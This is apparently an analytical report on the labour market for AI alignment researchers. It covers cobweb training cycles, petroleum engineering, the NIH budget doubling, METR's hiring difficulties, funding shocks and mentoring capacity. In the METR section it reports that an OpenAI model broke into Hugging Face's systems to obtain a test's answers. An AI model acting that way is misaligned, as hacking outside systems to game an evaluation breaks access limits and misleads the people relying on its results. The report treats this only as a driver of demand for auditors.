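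Suppose a field has 900 people and demand has just risen to 1,000. Each year 10% of the people in the field leave. If the field had 1,000 people, 100 would start training each year, enough to replace those who leave. That number rises by 0.6 for each person the field is short and falls by 0.6 for each person it has in excess. The table compares a one-year lag between starting training and entering the field with a four-year lag. In the four-year case, each yearly cohort already in training when demand rose had 90 people.

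| Year | Stock with a one-year lag | Stock with a four-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 970 | 900 |
| 2 | 991 | 900 |
| 4 | 999 | 970 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,145 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,046 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 874 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 811 |

With a one-year training lag, the field has nearly all the people it needs within two years. If the lag is four years and people's behaviour is unchanged, 160 people start training in each of the first four years, because the shortage looks just as bad each time. These classes enter the field one after another, and by year 8 it has 145 people too many. Enrolment then collapses, and by year 14 the field is 189 people short, nearly twice the original shortage.

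A planner could prevent much of this by counting the people in training as well as those already working. In year 1 of the four-year case, the workforce is still 100 people short, but 160 people have started training and two earlier classes of 90 are still in training.

In real markets, employers can also shorten the lag. The National Academy of Engineering notes that they can bring in an engineer from abroad on a temporary visa with no more than a year's delay, which makes cycles shorter and milder. Many trained engineers also do other work and form a large reserve. In 2013 only 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering said they worked as engineers. In the sciences, the National Academies describe postdoctoral researchers as a similar reserve that employers can draw on until it runs out. The equivalent for alignment is conversion, and former fellows who went back to other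 work may form another reserve.

### Petroleum engineers

Petroleum engineers are a useful case because the occupation is small, the training is specialised and demand moves with the oil price. Oil companies hired many of them in the 1970s, while the Trans-Alaska Pipeline was being built, and then very few for decades. By the early 2000s, the engineers hired in the 1970s were close to retirement.

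The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not predict the boom in petroleum engineering. In 2002 it expected the number of petroleum engineers to fall because, it reasoned, companies had already explored most of the country's oil-producing areas, and it kept forecasting a decline until 2008. After oil prices had risen and companies had begun extracting oil from shale, it forecast growth of 26% between 2012 and 2022. Then prices fell, and its next forecast was 10%. The bureau did correctly predict in 2002 that job prospects would be good. Although it expected the occupation to shrink, it also expected more engineers to leave than to graduate.

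Lynn and colleagues tracked what happened to pay and degrees:

| | Early 2000s | Peak or latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting pay, in 2014 dollars | $73,029 (2003) | $99,111 (2013) |
| Bachelor's degrees a year | 252 (2003) | 1,383 (2015) |
| Petroleum engineers at work | 23,604 (2003) | 37,340 (2013) |

Petroleum engineering clearly meets the wage test for a shortage. In 1997, petroleum engineers' starting salaries were only 2% higher than those of chemical engineers, the next best paid. By 2010, they were 32% higher.

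The researchers measured the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% change in pay. They got 2.4 from a survey of households and 5.7 from a survey of employers. The estimates differ so much mainly because the surveys give different counts of petroleum engineers in 2003, and the researchers advise caution with both. Even the lower figure implies that a 10% rise in pay goes with 24% more engineers over a decade. The new engineers were young, and the most common age in the occupation fell from just under 50 in 2003 to under 30 ten years later.

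The number of first-year petroleum students rose from 1,388 in autumn 2011 to 2,153 a year later. Some people in the field foresaw the glut. In 2013 the head and a former head of the petroleum department at Texas A&M University warned that jobs might not grow as fast as enrolment, and pointed to a similar expansion in the 1980s. Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin limited their own growth, but other universities took the students. Mississippi State reopened a programme it had suspended in 1995, expected 25 students in autumn 2015 and got 67.

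By then the oil price had collapsed. The share of new graduates who had found jobs in the oil and gas industry fell from 97% in 2012 and 95% in 2014 to two thirds in 2015. Many students who had started near the peak of the boom had not yet graduated.

This looks like a cobweb, but it doesn't fit the simple model very well. The number of degrees rose from 521 in 2008 to 1,030 in 2011. Most people who graduated in those years would have started between 2004 and 2007, when starting pay was almost flat. Pay didn't jump until between 2008 and 2009, when it went from $73,711 to $91,275. Some students probably transferred from other subjects partway through, which the Texas A&M editorial describes as common. Others may have read about retirements and rising oil prices and expected there to be jobs. The number of graduates was already worrying, but it became a glut only when the oil price fell, which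 students could hardly have predicted.

### Students who look ahead

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested whether students could be more far-sighted than Freeman's model allows. The National Academies describe an earlier version of their model, which has four parts:

- Pay depends on the stock of engineers and on things that change demand, such as spending on research.
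- The number of new students depends on the pay they expect over a career in engineering, on prospects in other professions and on how many students entered the year before.
- The stock changes from year to year by the same stock-and-flow sum that medical planners use.
- The value of a career is the sum of expected future pay, with distant years counting for less.

Assuming that students weigh pay over a whole career is a big change from the cobweb model. A student might expect engineers to earn 20% more than usual for the first three years after graduation and normal pay for the next 27. If each year's pay counts for 5% less than the year before, the whole career is worth only about 3.5% more, while a student who looks only at today's pay sees a 20% rise.

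Far-sighted students also consider how many others are becoming engineers. Ryoo and Rosen found that fewer students enter the field when they expect there to be a large stock of engineers by the time they graduate. Full engineering schools alone therefore deter some newcomers.

Ryoo and Rosen modelled students' expectations in several ways. In one version, students looked only at current pay, which produces the cobweb. In others, students used past pay, estimates of future pay, or both. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead, at least in part, and that a model with this assumption fits the American data reasonably well.

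In the earlier example, the whole disagreement is about what students expect when pay is 136. If they expect it to stay there, 129 of them train and pay falls to 107. If they realize that others will train too and expect 120, 116 train and pay goes directly to 120. If they expect 128, halfway between, about 122 train and pay falls to 114. Each swing is then 60% smaller than the last, compared with 20% smaller when students expect pay to stay the same. Freeman assumes students of the first kind, Ryoo and Rosen assume the second, and real students are probably somewhere in between.

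It is hard to tell from past data how far ahead students look. A run of shocks to demand, such as the space race or an oil boom, produces waves in pay and enrolment whether or not students look ahead. Either way, there will also be a glut if demand falls unexpectedly while they are training. The difference is clearest after a single, lasting rise in demand, but such cases are rare. Pay should later fall below its long-run level under the cobweb model, whereas far-sighted students should bring it down without overshooting.

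Economists who discussed the model at the National Academies' workshop doubted it would work as well for people with doctorates. Training takes longer, so students must predict demand much further ahead, and turning points appear in the data only years after they happen. Students may also overrate their chances of success and enter even when typical pay is low. Research grants also create jobs for doctoral students whether or not employers will need them after they graduate. This last objection applies directly to alignment fellowships, because donors fund them regardless of how many fellows employers plan to hire.

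### What a planner can do about each kind of student

If newcomers follow current pay, a planner can help by funding more training places when jobs are scarce and fewer when pay is high. Even publishing the number of people in training would help, because it would show newcomers how much competition to expect, which current pay doesn't reflect.

If newcomers already look ahead, a planner has less to correct. Ryoo and Rosen conclude that subsidies to train people ahead of demand are misplaced unless policymakers know more about the future market than the people in it. Subsidised places also displace other entrants. Suppose a funder in the earlier example pays for ten extra engineers in every training period, whatever the pay. The market then settles with about 122 engineers instead of 116 and pay of 114 instead of 120. The lower pay deters more than four people who would otherwise have trained,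 so the ten funded places add fewer than six engineers.

That calculation holds in the long run for either kind of student. Students who look ahead and know about the subsidy hold back at once. If students follow current pay instead, all ten are extra at first, pay drops to 110, and another round of swings begins.

In alignment, some planners have better information than newcomers. A laboratory knows how many people it plans to hire next year, and a grantmaker knows which budgets it expects to renew, although its own decisions can also start a surge. Announcing these hiring and funding plans would cost much less than paying for places and would help far-sighted newcomers more. However, neither planner knows much about demand in five years, so Ryoo and Rosen's condition is hard to meet for a doctorate and easier for a fellowship.

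### Is alignment research short of people?

METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, is the best recent case of an employer that says it cannot find enough people. In August 2026 its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would like to be many times larger, but there were too few suitable researchers. It was offering up to $503,000 a year. The details come from *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an account of the Business Insider article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. METR had 35 staff, compared with the 31 full-time equivalents McAleese had counted in September 2025, so it had grown by perhaps an eighth in a year.

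This sounds like a shortage by the economist's definition, since METR has posts and money but cannot fill the posts at the pay it offers. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI laboratories, but its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. For a researcher who could get both a salary and shares elsewhere, METR's offer may be well below the going rate. Part of its difficulty would then resemble the servant shortage, except that METR cannot give shares in itself, and it refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees to protect its independence.

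The wage test gives a mixed result. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000. By June, its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) listed $285,548 to $503,116, and *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered about the same in August. If the posts are comparable, pay rose 12 to 14% within months. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical blog post, reports that METR advertised in September for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins at $402,048 to $578,583.

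Older advertisements make the trend less convincing. In spring 2024 METR was offering research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and the range for another METR post already went up to $555,000. The top of a range is also a poor guide to what most recruits earn. Even a clear rise would have to be compared with pay for similar work at AI companies. If that pay also rose by 14%, METR was only keeping up, and any shortage is of people with AI skills in general.

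Arrow and Capron's idea fits METR better than a simple shortage does, because demand for METR's work is growing fast. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes a new practice of placing researchers inside AI laboratories to investigate incidents and test the systems that monitor AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR to help investigate. Congress was also discussing a bill that would require outside safety audits of large developers. If demand keeps growing faster than METR can raise pay and hire, its posts could stay empty for years.

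One likely reason METR does not offer more is that it would have to raise the pay of existing staff as well. If an extra $50,000 attracted one more researcher, and METR gave the same rise to all 35 people already there, the rises would cost $1.75 million a year. With the new researcher's salary of $553,000, that one hire would cost $2.3 million a year. Higher pay might also just draw a researcher away from another safety organisation and leave it with a vacancy, because the number of experienced researchers is nearly fixed in the short run, like the number of engineers in 1958.

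Beginners, by contrast, are in surplus by the economist's definition: at the stipends on offer, far more people want places than there are places. MATS made about one offer for every 18 applicants for summer 2026, and the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of applicants.

These rates exaggerate the surplus somewhat, because people apply to several programmes. If someone applies to five programmes that each accept 5% of applicants, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one offer is about 23%. The true figure is lower because programmes tend to choose the same candidates. Some rejected applicants may also be unable to do the work, so the surplus of capable researchers may be smaller than the surplus of applicants.

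A field can have too few senior researchers and too many beginners at the same time if employers cannot use one in place of the other. METR's top salary would pay almost eight MATS stipends for a full year. If eight beginners could do the work of one experienced evaluator, METR could easily grow by hiring them. It has not done so, which suggests they cannot, at least without more supervision than METR can spare. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, would like the field to be ten times larger, but growing it tenfold by adding beginners might not fill METR's vacancies.

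Each group could go through its own cycle. A fellowship takes less than a year, so a surplus of new fellows can shrink quickly once people hear that jobs are hard to find. Experienced researchers take much longer to train, and nobody knows how long. A newcomer who sees a $503,000 salary today may need many years to qualify for it, and every class that starts in the meantime will see the same vacancies, as in the example with the four-year lag. Newcomers can't allow for the competition as Ryoo and Rosen's students did, because nobody publishes a count of people at each stage of training.

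METR could help planners by publishing the results of its hiring. It usually selects people through some mix of technical tests, interviews and a work trial. If strong candidates pass and then choose an AI company, METR has a problem with pay, and more fellowships will not solve it soon. If hardly anyone passes, higher pay would mostly attract more applicants who fail, and the field needs more people with the skills METR tests for.

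## Funding surges and collapses

Booms in petroleum engineering follow the oil price, but in research a funder often causes them. A government or foundation doubles its spending within a few years and then stops increasing it, so people who chose their training during the growth finish after it has ended. This can produce a glut of researchers even if pay never changes, whereas a cobweb cycle works through pay.

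### A bigger budget and a growing one

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 10% leave each year, so it needs 100 recruits a year to stay the same size. A funder that wants to expand the field to 1,500 can pay for 100 extra posts a year for five years, or 50 a year for ten.

| Year | Researchers, five-year plan | Recruits that year | Researchers, ten-year plan | Recruits that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
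| 1 | 1,100 | 200 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 240 | 1,250 | 170 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,300 | 175 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,500 | 195 |
| 11 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,500 | 150 |

Under the five-year plan, the field is larger and better funded in year 6 than it was when most of its trainees applied, and there have been no cuts. But its growth has ended, so training programmes that were producing 240 recruits can now place only 150, leaving 90 without a place. The ten-year plan leads to a drop half as large.

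Alignment research is more exposed to a halt in growth because it is growing faster. Under the earlier projection of 21% growth and 10% attrition, the field needs 192 entrants in the first year. If growth then stopped at 750 researchers, the field would need only 75 entrants the next year, to replace those who leave.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) use the same stock-and-flow calculation in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, taken from a theory of how firms buy machinery. A firm that wants more machines buys many at once and then hardly any. They also argue that rapid growth is more expensive, because setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of posts added each year, the five-year plan causes twice as much disruption as the ten-year plan (5 × 100² against 10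 × 50²).

However, the slower plan provides 1,250 fewer years of research over the ten years. A funder who thinks the next five years matter most might reasonably accept the disruption.

### Doubling the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main funder of basic biological research in American universities. In 1998 a bipartisan group in Congress wanted to double its budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 76% increase after adjusting for consumer price inflation. It had grown by 40% over the decade before 1998.

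The budget's growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stopped for the next two years. Costs kept rising, so by 2007 the budget could buy 10.9% less research than at its peak.

The main prize for a biomedical scientist is an R01 grant, which pays for a laboratory of one's own. These figures cover R01s and a few similar grants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants | 6,161 | 7,380 | 8,180 |
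| Share who got a grant | 24.4% | 22.8% | 16.6% |
| Previously funded applicants | 10,978 | 12,647 | 14,766 |
| Share who got a grant | 40.1% | 41.5% | 29.5% |
| All scientists who got a grant | 5,905 | 6,923 | 5,704 |

During the doubling, applicants and grants increased at about the same rate, so the chance of getting a grant hardly changed. After 2003, applicants kept increasing while grants fell. By 2006 there were a third more applicants than in 1998, but slightly fewer got a grant.

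The NIH still had most of its new money by then. Measured against the cost of research, its budget had risen by 66% and then fallen by 10.9%, which left it nearly 50% higher than in 1998. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, claims that most of the increase had been lost, but their own figures contradict this. The money paid for so few new grants partly because each was bigger. The average award for a new project rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006, far faster than prices. The NIH also still had to pay for grants it had awarded in earlier years.

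Scientists responded to the cuts by applying more often. Suppose 1,000 scientists each send in one proposal for 240 grants, so each proposal has a 24% chance. If the funder cuts the grants to 160 and everyone sends in two proposals to compensate, the reviewers have twice as much to read and each proposal's chance falls to 8%. Something like this happened at the NIH, where scientists who won a grant for a new project needed an average of 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 by 2007. Many had to revise and resubmit, which delayed their projects by perhaps a year.

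### What happened to the trainees

Doctoral students and postdocs do much of the laboratory work in biology, and senior scientists hire more of them when grants increase. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs rose quickly during the doubling, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Many of the extra postdocs came from abroad, and about half of these had earned their doctorates there, so American laboratories could expand without waiting for American universities to train people.

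The shortage of permanent jobs began before the doubling, which made it worse but was not its main cause. There were 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured life scientists in 1987 and 77 in 1999, a year into the doubling. During the doubling, postdocs in biology increased by 18% and senior life-science faculty by 13%, a fairly small difference. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to do so. The end of the doubling also removed the growth that might have eased the shortage.

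The age at which scientists get their first R01 grant is even weaker evidence against the doubling. The average was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The share of R01 grants going to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of this to the way universities organise research, which gives older scientists an advantage in winning grants and keeps younger ones working for them. They don't blame the doubling, but they criticise the NIH for not using the extra $13 billion a year to help young scientists become independent.

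It is unclear how much extra science came from doubling the NIH budget. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. It might have grown more slowly without the doubling, and a count of papers can miss improvements in quality. One study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, and found that a grant had a small effect on how much they published. The effect was larger for younger scientists.

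The NIH also employs scientists directly. It cut the number of laboratory heads at its own institutes by 9%, from more than 1,000. This matters for alignment planners because cuts can reach senior posts as well as junior ones, and experienced researchers take longest to replace.

### When new money raises pay

Foreign postdocs could move to the United States within months. Where new researchers can't arrive that quickly, a funder may end up paying the same people more. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year on 500 researchers at $200,000 each, and donors raise the total to $150 million. At the old salary, this would employ 750 people. If employers competing for scarce researchers raise pay to $240,000, it employs only 625, and half of the new $50 million goes to higher salaries.

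Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research, especially in occupations that depended on defence work. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers changes little in the short run when pay rises. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, lists aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those who benefited. The pay of civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not rise in the same way, which makes it less likely that the increases were just part of a general rise in engineers' pay.

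Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of government research spending may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, and so did less research.

Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* discusses a study of about 70 years of American research spending, in which spending increases tended to come before rises in the number of new doctorates and researchers.

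In alignment research, the effect should be strongest for experienced researchers, whose number is nearly fixed in the short run. It should be weaker for machine-learning engineers moving into alignment, because AI companies employ so many engineers like them that safety donors can hardly affect what they earn.

### The collapse of FTX

The AI safety field lost a major donor in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues funded the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that opened early that year. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the fund gave away $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety, before FTX went bankrupt in November. At $200,000 a person, $32 million would pay 160 people for a year, and McAleese estimated that the whole field had 400 people in 2022.

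The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had already received money had to worry that the bankruptcy lawyers would ask for it back. Open Philanthropy made emergency grants to some of those affected, and one of its grantmakers worked on little else until late January 2023.

No one seems to have counted the trainees who lost a stipend or gave up on the field. McAleese's yearly totals can't show how many did, because they hold each organisation's size constant.

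The field as a whole kept growing. One likely reason is that the largest donor's fortune came from Facebook and did not depend on cryptocurrency, so that donor could still fund the work. Growth over the next three years probably did little to help trainees whose stipends stopped in November 2022.

### The money expected from AI

The next surge may be much bigger. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that this figure is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Listed shares are easier to sell, and therefore easier for founders, employees and early investors to donate.

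Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share when it listed on 19 November 2026, the largest offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, amid investors' fears of an AI bubble, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

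OpenAI has not gone public and has delayed its listing. In September it ruled out a listing in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). It has also cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because they were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). So only one of Berger's two conditions has been met.

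According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. If the company's pledge means 5% of the whole business, it was worth about $75 billion at the offer price, $104 billion at the first day's peak and $86 billion by mid-afternoon. That drop of about $18 billion is more than three times what philanthropists had given to AI safety in total by mid-2026, which 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates at less than $5 billion.

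If the $40 billion a year comes at all, most of it will go to other causes. 80,000 Hours thinks AI safety might receive about $5 billion a year. For comparison, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expects to grant about $1 billion for AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz gives. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads and computing, $5 billion would pay for 10,000 of them, at least ten times as many as the field has now.

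Donors could not spend it that way for years, because those people don't exist yet. Some of the money would go to policy, computing and other work, and some to higher pay, the effect Goolsbee found. Much of the rest might go into training, which is easier to expand than the number of experienced researchers. The NIH's experience matters most here. A jump from $1 billion to $5 billion over a few years would bring in large classes of fellows, and even if giving then stayed at $5 billion, many of them would finish training after the number of posts had stopped growing.

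### Why the money could disappear all at once

Suppose two donors each give alignment research $50 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of losing everything in the next two years. If their fortunes are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both lose everything. If both have all their money in the same AI company, the chance is 10%. Expected funding is $90 million a year in both cases, so a planner who looked only at that figure would miss a tenfold difference in the risk of losing all funding.

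AI safety funding is coming to depend more on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's founders and staff hold Anthropic shares, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. If the field's older donors have also invested heavily in AI, as Chen suspects, a fall in the value of AI companies would leave old and new donors with less money at the same time.

Chen wrote a list of questions for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026 and published it in November with comments from about five people. The first question is how likely AI companies' value or revenue is to fall drastically, perhaps by 80%, within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested having AI systems forecast it because, the commenter said, they now forecast better than people. None of this is a careful estimate, but even a 10% risk is too large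 for a planner to ignore.

A crash in AI share prices would do less damage to the field's funding if donors had already sold some of their shares. A donor with $10 billion in AI shares who gives away 5% of it each year gives $500 million. After an 80% fall, the donor would give $100 million at the same rate, or $300 million if they had sold half of the shares before the fall and kept the cash. Anthropic's listing therefore makes a crash less dangerous for the field if donors use it to sell, but people who hold OpenAI shares have fewer chances to sell. Reserves and multi-year grants could also reduce the damage.

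When FTX collapsed in 2022, researchers who lost grants could apply to AI laboratories. In an AI crash, the laboratories would be cutting staff too, and hundreds of their own safety researchers might be competing with grantees for jobs at nonprofits. Tax-funded bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute would be safer, unless the crash also hurt government budgets. One commenter had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but did not know whether to believe it.

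### Would researchers still be needed?

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because "funding is worth much less in that world". AI companies would probably lose most of their value because AI had proved less powerful, or slower to improve, than investors expected. Dangerous systems would then be further away, leaving more time to make them safe. Another commenter thought a crash would make AI systems much less likely to start improving themselves soon, and Chen mostly agreed.

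This is plausible, but a crash can have other causes. Between 2000 and 2002, the Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost nearly 80% of its value while internet use grew. AI companies could likewise build better models every year and still lose most of their value, for instance if competition forced down their prices. OpenAI's lower valuation target is a small example, since its models did not get worse between September and December. Chen also raises the possibility that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Anthropic's donors would then lose their money while someone else carried on building advanced AI.

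If AI kept improving after a crash, demand for alignment researchers would fall but the need for them would stay the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crash within two years, and AI keeps improving in half of those cases. The field then has a 5% chance of facing its present problems with a fifth of its present AI money.

Even if AI progress did stall, the need for alignment researchers would have to fall about as far as funding to avoid a shortage. Suppose the field needed only half as many researchers after a stall, and donors had lost 80% of their money. At today's pay, donors could employ a fifth of the present number. Pay would probably fall too, because AI companies would be hiring less. If it fell by 30%, the same money would employ about 29% of the present number, still well short of the half needed.

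If dangerous AI were ten years further away, the field could close most of its fellowships for beginners for a while and reopen them later, since a fellowship takes less than a year. Letting experienced researchers go would be riskier. Some would come back when funding returned, but others would have settled in new careers, and replacing them could take many years.

The reply also does little for people already in training. A fellow who loses a stipend has to find another job, even if the world turns out to need fewer alignment researchers. When the doubling ended in biology, much of the harm fell on the students and postdocs who had trained during it, and alignment fellows would be in the same position.

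## How many newcomers the senior researchers can supervise

A large donation can pay for thousands of alignment fellowships within a year, but the experienced researchers needed to guide the fellows take much longer to develop. Supervision capacity, the number of newcomers that senior researchers can guide without loss of quality, is one of several limits on how fast the field can grow. For example, a programme might have 2,000 applicants, money for 120 fellows and mentors for 90, while employers will soon have 60 posts to fill. More money or applicants would not let the programme train more people. More mentors would let it train up to 120, but employers would still hire only 60.

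The tightest limit on intake differs between programmes and changes over time. In winter 2023–24, MATS lacked the money to take as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and the savings paid for about 18 of the 63 places. By September 2026 it was taking about 300 fellows a year, and a job advertisement, MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), lists funding, office space, housing and research management as constraints that keep changing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships leave places empty, although many also have acceptance rates below 3%. Either these programmes get too few good applicants, or they have too little time to find them.

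### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They came from AI laboratories, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and fewer were about governance.

Technical organisations described a shortage of people who can supervise. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before quality falls, so an organisation with enough money may still be unable to take on beginners. Such organisations look for people who can choose their own direction and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, employers trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This helps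 explain why METR can struggle to fill posts even though thousands of people apply for fellowships.

Some larger organisations had a different problem. They could have supervised more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

MATS describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It does not report how many interviewees held each view, and it chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring.

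The interviewees also predicted, for example, that automation would increase the demand for people who can set research agendas. A reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in the previous edition, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, for which yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews in early 2024. A respondent replied that MATS had not expressly done so, but that their own impression was that the predictions were "directionally correct".

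The finding on supervision has a little independent support. According to a comment on the 2024 edition, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hires in April 2024 and expected management capacity to limit its growth. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also agrees with the interviews, but acknowledges that it relies heavily on MATS for its evidence.

### What a newcomer costs a supervisor

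Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and a mean of three, communicating with them. That is 20 to 30 hours per fellow over the ten-week programme. Mentors probably spent more time reading drafts and thinking about the projects.

Mentors who gained time from MATS's support staff valued it at an average of $690 an hour. At that rate, the mentor time each fellow used was worth $14,000 to $21,000. Kidd's figure of $40,800 for an additional fellow may not include the value of this time, since the mentors are volunteers.

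MATS also asked mentors what they would have given up to take one more fellow. Of those mentors, 95% named progress on their own projects and 20% named time with their other fellows. The 20% were at or near the limit of how many fellows they could supervise. Most of the others could still have taken another fellow, but their own research would have slowed.

Supervising everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026 might take about 31 years of senior researchers' working time, or 60,000 hours, if there are 2,000 fellows and each needs three hours a week for ten weeks. New employees need guidance for much longer. If each needed four hours a week for four years, the 192 entrants required for a year of 21% growth in the field would take up 77 years of senior researchers' time. They could strain the field more than the fellows do, even though there are only about a tenth as many of them.

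### When supervision pays for itself

A senior researcher who guides newcomers does less research now, in return for more senior researchers later. A small model shows how long the field has to wait. It has four quantities:

- h is the share of a senior researcher's time that each newcomer takes.
- k is the number of newcomers each senior guides, so supervision takes k × h of the senior's time.
- L is the number of years until a newcomer can guide others.
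- f is the fraction of newcomers who become senior researchers.

Each newcomer costs h × L years of senior research during training and then adds an average of f years of it annually. The field has recovered its investment after this many years:

L + (h × L) / f

The values below are assumptions, and the last two are little more than guesses.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers at the start | 100 | A round number |
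| Newcomers per senior (k) | 2 | MATS mentors had about three each in winter 2023–24 |
| Time per newcomer (h) | 10% | Four hours a week, slightly more than fellows reported |
| Years to become senior (L) | 4 | No data |
| Fraction who become senior (f) | 25% | No data; MATS mentors thought 16% of fellows could found a safety organisation within a year |

The 100 seniors supervise for a fifth of their time, so the field loses 20 person-years of senior research annually, or 80 over the four years. Then 50 of the 200 newcomers become seniors and add 50 person-years of research annually. They make up the loss in another 1.6 years, partway through year 6. If 10% of the new seniors left each year, the field would still make up the loss in year 6.

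This assumes that the seniors train one group and stop. They could instead keep training newcomers, with each new senior taking on two as well. The table shows the total research gained or lost, in years of senior work, compared with a field in which nobody supervises.

| End of year | Supervision stops after year 4 | All seniors keep supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −80 | −80 |
| 6 | +20 | −40 |
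| 8 | +120 | 0 |
| 10 | +220 | +160 |
| 12 | +320 | +320 |
| 14 | +420 | +660 |

Continuing to supervise delays the break-even point to the end of year 8 and doesn't produce more research than stopping until after year 12. By then the field has more than three times as many seniors as it started with.

The result depends heavily on f, the fraction of newcomers who become seniors. If f is only 10%, a single group takes eight years to break even instead of 5.6. If training takes eight years and the other values stay the same, the group takes just over 11 years to break even.

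An individual employer waits longer than the field to break even. If half the people it trains leave for other organisations once they are senior, the wait is 7.2 years. The employer may do better to hire someone trained elsewhere, but if every employer does this, the field will train too few people. Donors could reduce the problem by paying employers for the time their senior staff spend on supervision.

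The model may be too pessimistic because it leaves out the newcomers' own research. With these numbers, a newcomer who produces a tenth as much as a senior researcher immediately makes up for the supervisor's lost time. Some probably do, since MATS mentors often mentioned progress on their own projects as a benefit of mentoring. They also thought their mentoring had improved by 18% on average, so supervising fellows may increase supervision capacity. But a newcomer whose experiments the mentor has to redo takes more of the mentor's time than the model assumes.

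### How many newcomers are too many

The break-even formula does not include k, the number of newcomers per senior. If each newcomer takes the same amount of a senior's time and has the same chance of becoming a senior, supervising four newcomers instead of two doubles both the research lost and the number of seniors gained.

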